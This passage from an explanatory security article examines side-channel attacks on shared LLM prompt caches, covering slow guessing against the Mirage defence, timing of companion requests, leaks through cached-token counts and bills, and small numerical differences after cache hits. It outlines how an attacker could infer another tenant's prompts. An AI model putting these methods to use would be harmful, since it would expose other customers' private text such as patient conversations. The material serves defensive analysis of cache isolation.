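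Even with separate scores, it is unclear how Mirage would handle a busy doctor's requests. If the metered prefix is the clinic's preamble, every new patient and every further message in a conversation counts as a new continuation. Applied literally, the default rule would delay the doctor's replies from the second question on. Separate caches would be faster here, since the doctor's own history would still produce quick hits. An operator could choose longer prefixes or allow more guesses before delays begin, but either change would also help an attacker.

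### Slow guessing and companion requests

A patient attacker can wait for the score to fall between guesses. Yan and Zhang tested a worst case in which the score returned to zero before every guess, the victim's entry stayed in the cache, and the attacker's own guesses left no copies. The attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. When Mirage also counted exact repeats, which stopped the attacker from taking several readings of the same guess, the success rate fell to 25.5%. These results are for the smallest model, which normally leaks the least, so a larger model might leak more.

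Yan and Zhang argue that the three conditions can't hold together in practice, because the cache would evict the victim's entry while the attacker waited. If evictions happen at random and entries last m minutes on average, the chance that an entry survives T minutes is e^(−T/m). Ten guesses at ten minutes each take 100 minutes. An entry with an average lifetime of 30 minutes would have a 4% chance of surviving that long, but one with an average lifetime of 12 hours would have an 87% chance. The argument is much weaker for services that deliberately keep entries for hours.

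Delaying responses at the gateway also doesn't hide a hit's effect on other requests. Sun and Xiao showed that a hit lets the requests queued behind it finish sooner. An attacker could surround a guess with requests made of ordinary public text and time those requests instead of the guess. Mirage doesn't delay public text, and Yan and Zhang did not test this attack. Even delaying every sensitive request might not stop it, because the engine still does less work after a hit.

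### Signs other than time

Many services include a cached-token count in each reply, and DeepSeek's count revealed hits that Gu and colleagues could not detect from the timings. If such a service shared its cache between customers, even perfect padding would not hide hits, because the count would reveal one from a single request, however busy the server was. Yan and Zhang say their defence does not cover token counts.

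Client programs rely on these counts. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of caching bugs in AI agents, found 23 cases, or 19% of its sample, in which caching worked but the program added up or displayed the counts incorrectly. Removing the counts to protect a shared cache would also make it harder for honest customers to notice when their caching fails.

The bill can reveal the same information. If a service charges $1 per million tokens and discounts cached tokens by 90%, a 2,119-token prompt costs about 0.21 cents uncached and 0.02 cents fully cached. A customer who sends no other requests could see the difference in their account balance if the service reports charges that precisely.

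A provider could hide both signs by charging the full price for hits on other tenants' entries and reporting those tokens as uncached. To do this, it would have to track which text each tenant has sent, which is much of the bookkeeping that separate caches require.

### Small differences in the output

A cache hit can also change the numbers in a reply. Reusing stored keys and values would give the same result as recomputing them if arithmetic were exact, but computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can slightly change the total. After a hit, an engine may process the prompt in differently sized pieces, which can change that order.

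Gu and colleagues found such differences in OpenAI's embedding model. When they sent one prompt 25 times, the first number in the embedding was 0.00535751 in all six of the fast replies and 0.00534875 in most of the slower ones. Across their examples, the differences were about 10^-4 to 10^-5 per number. They suspected that the service stored cached data at lower precision. Some slow replies had other values, perhaps from different types of processor, so the differences were not a perfect sign of a cache hit.

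A tiny numerical difference can change a word in a language model's output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared cached and recomputed replies to school mathematics problems. The model always chose the most likely next token and handled one request at a time. With a 7-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers, the text differed for 3.5% of problems. With quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits, it differed for 41.5% to 48.0%. Repeating either method from the same cache state always gave the same text, so the differences came from using the cache.

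Some APIs also return each token's probability, which can differ between a cache hit and a miss even when the words are the same. In tests with longer tasks, using the cache typically changed the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens by 0.028 with the 16-bit model and by 0.16 with a 4-bit version.

The study examines whether results can be reproduced and does not test whether one customer could use these differences to detect another's prompts. An attacker would need to know what a hit and a miss look like for the same text, and on a busy service, processing requests together can also change the rounding. The differences are therefore a less reliable sign than a token count. But delaying a reply doesn't remove them, because it changes only when the numbers arrive. Engines can avoid them by calculating in the same order with and without the cache. SGLang offers a mode that does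 this with two of its three methods for computing attention, though it runs more slowly.

With a separate cache for each tenant, the service doesn't need to hide any of these signs. The second customer still sees quick replies, cached-token counts, discounts and slightly different numbers, but they all result from text that customer sent. The clinic can still use the counts to check its own savings.
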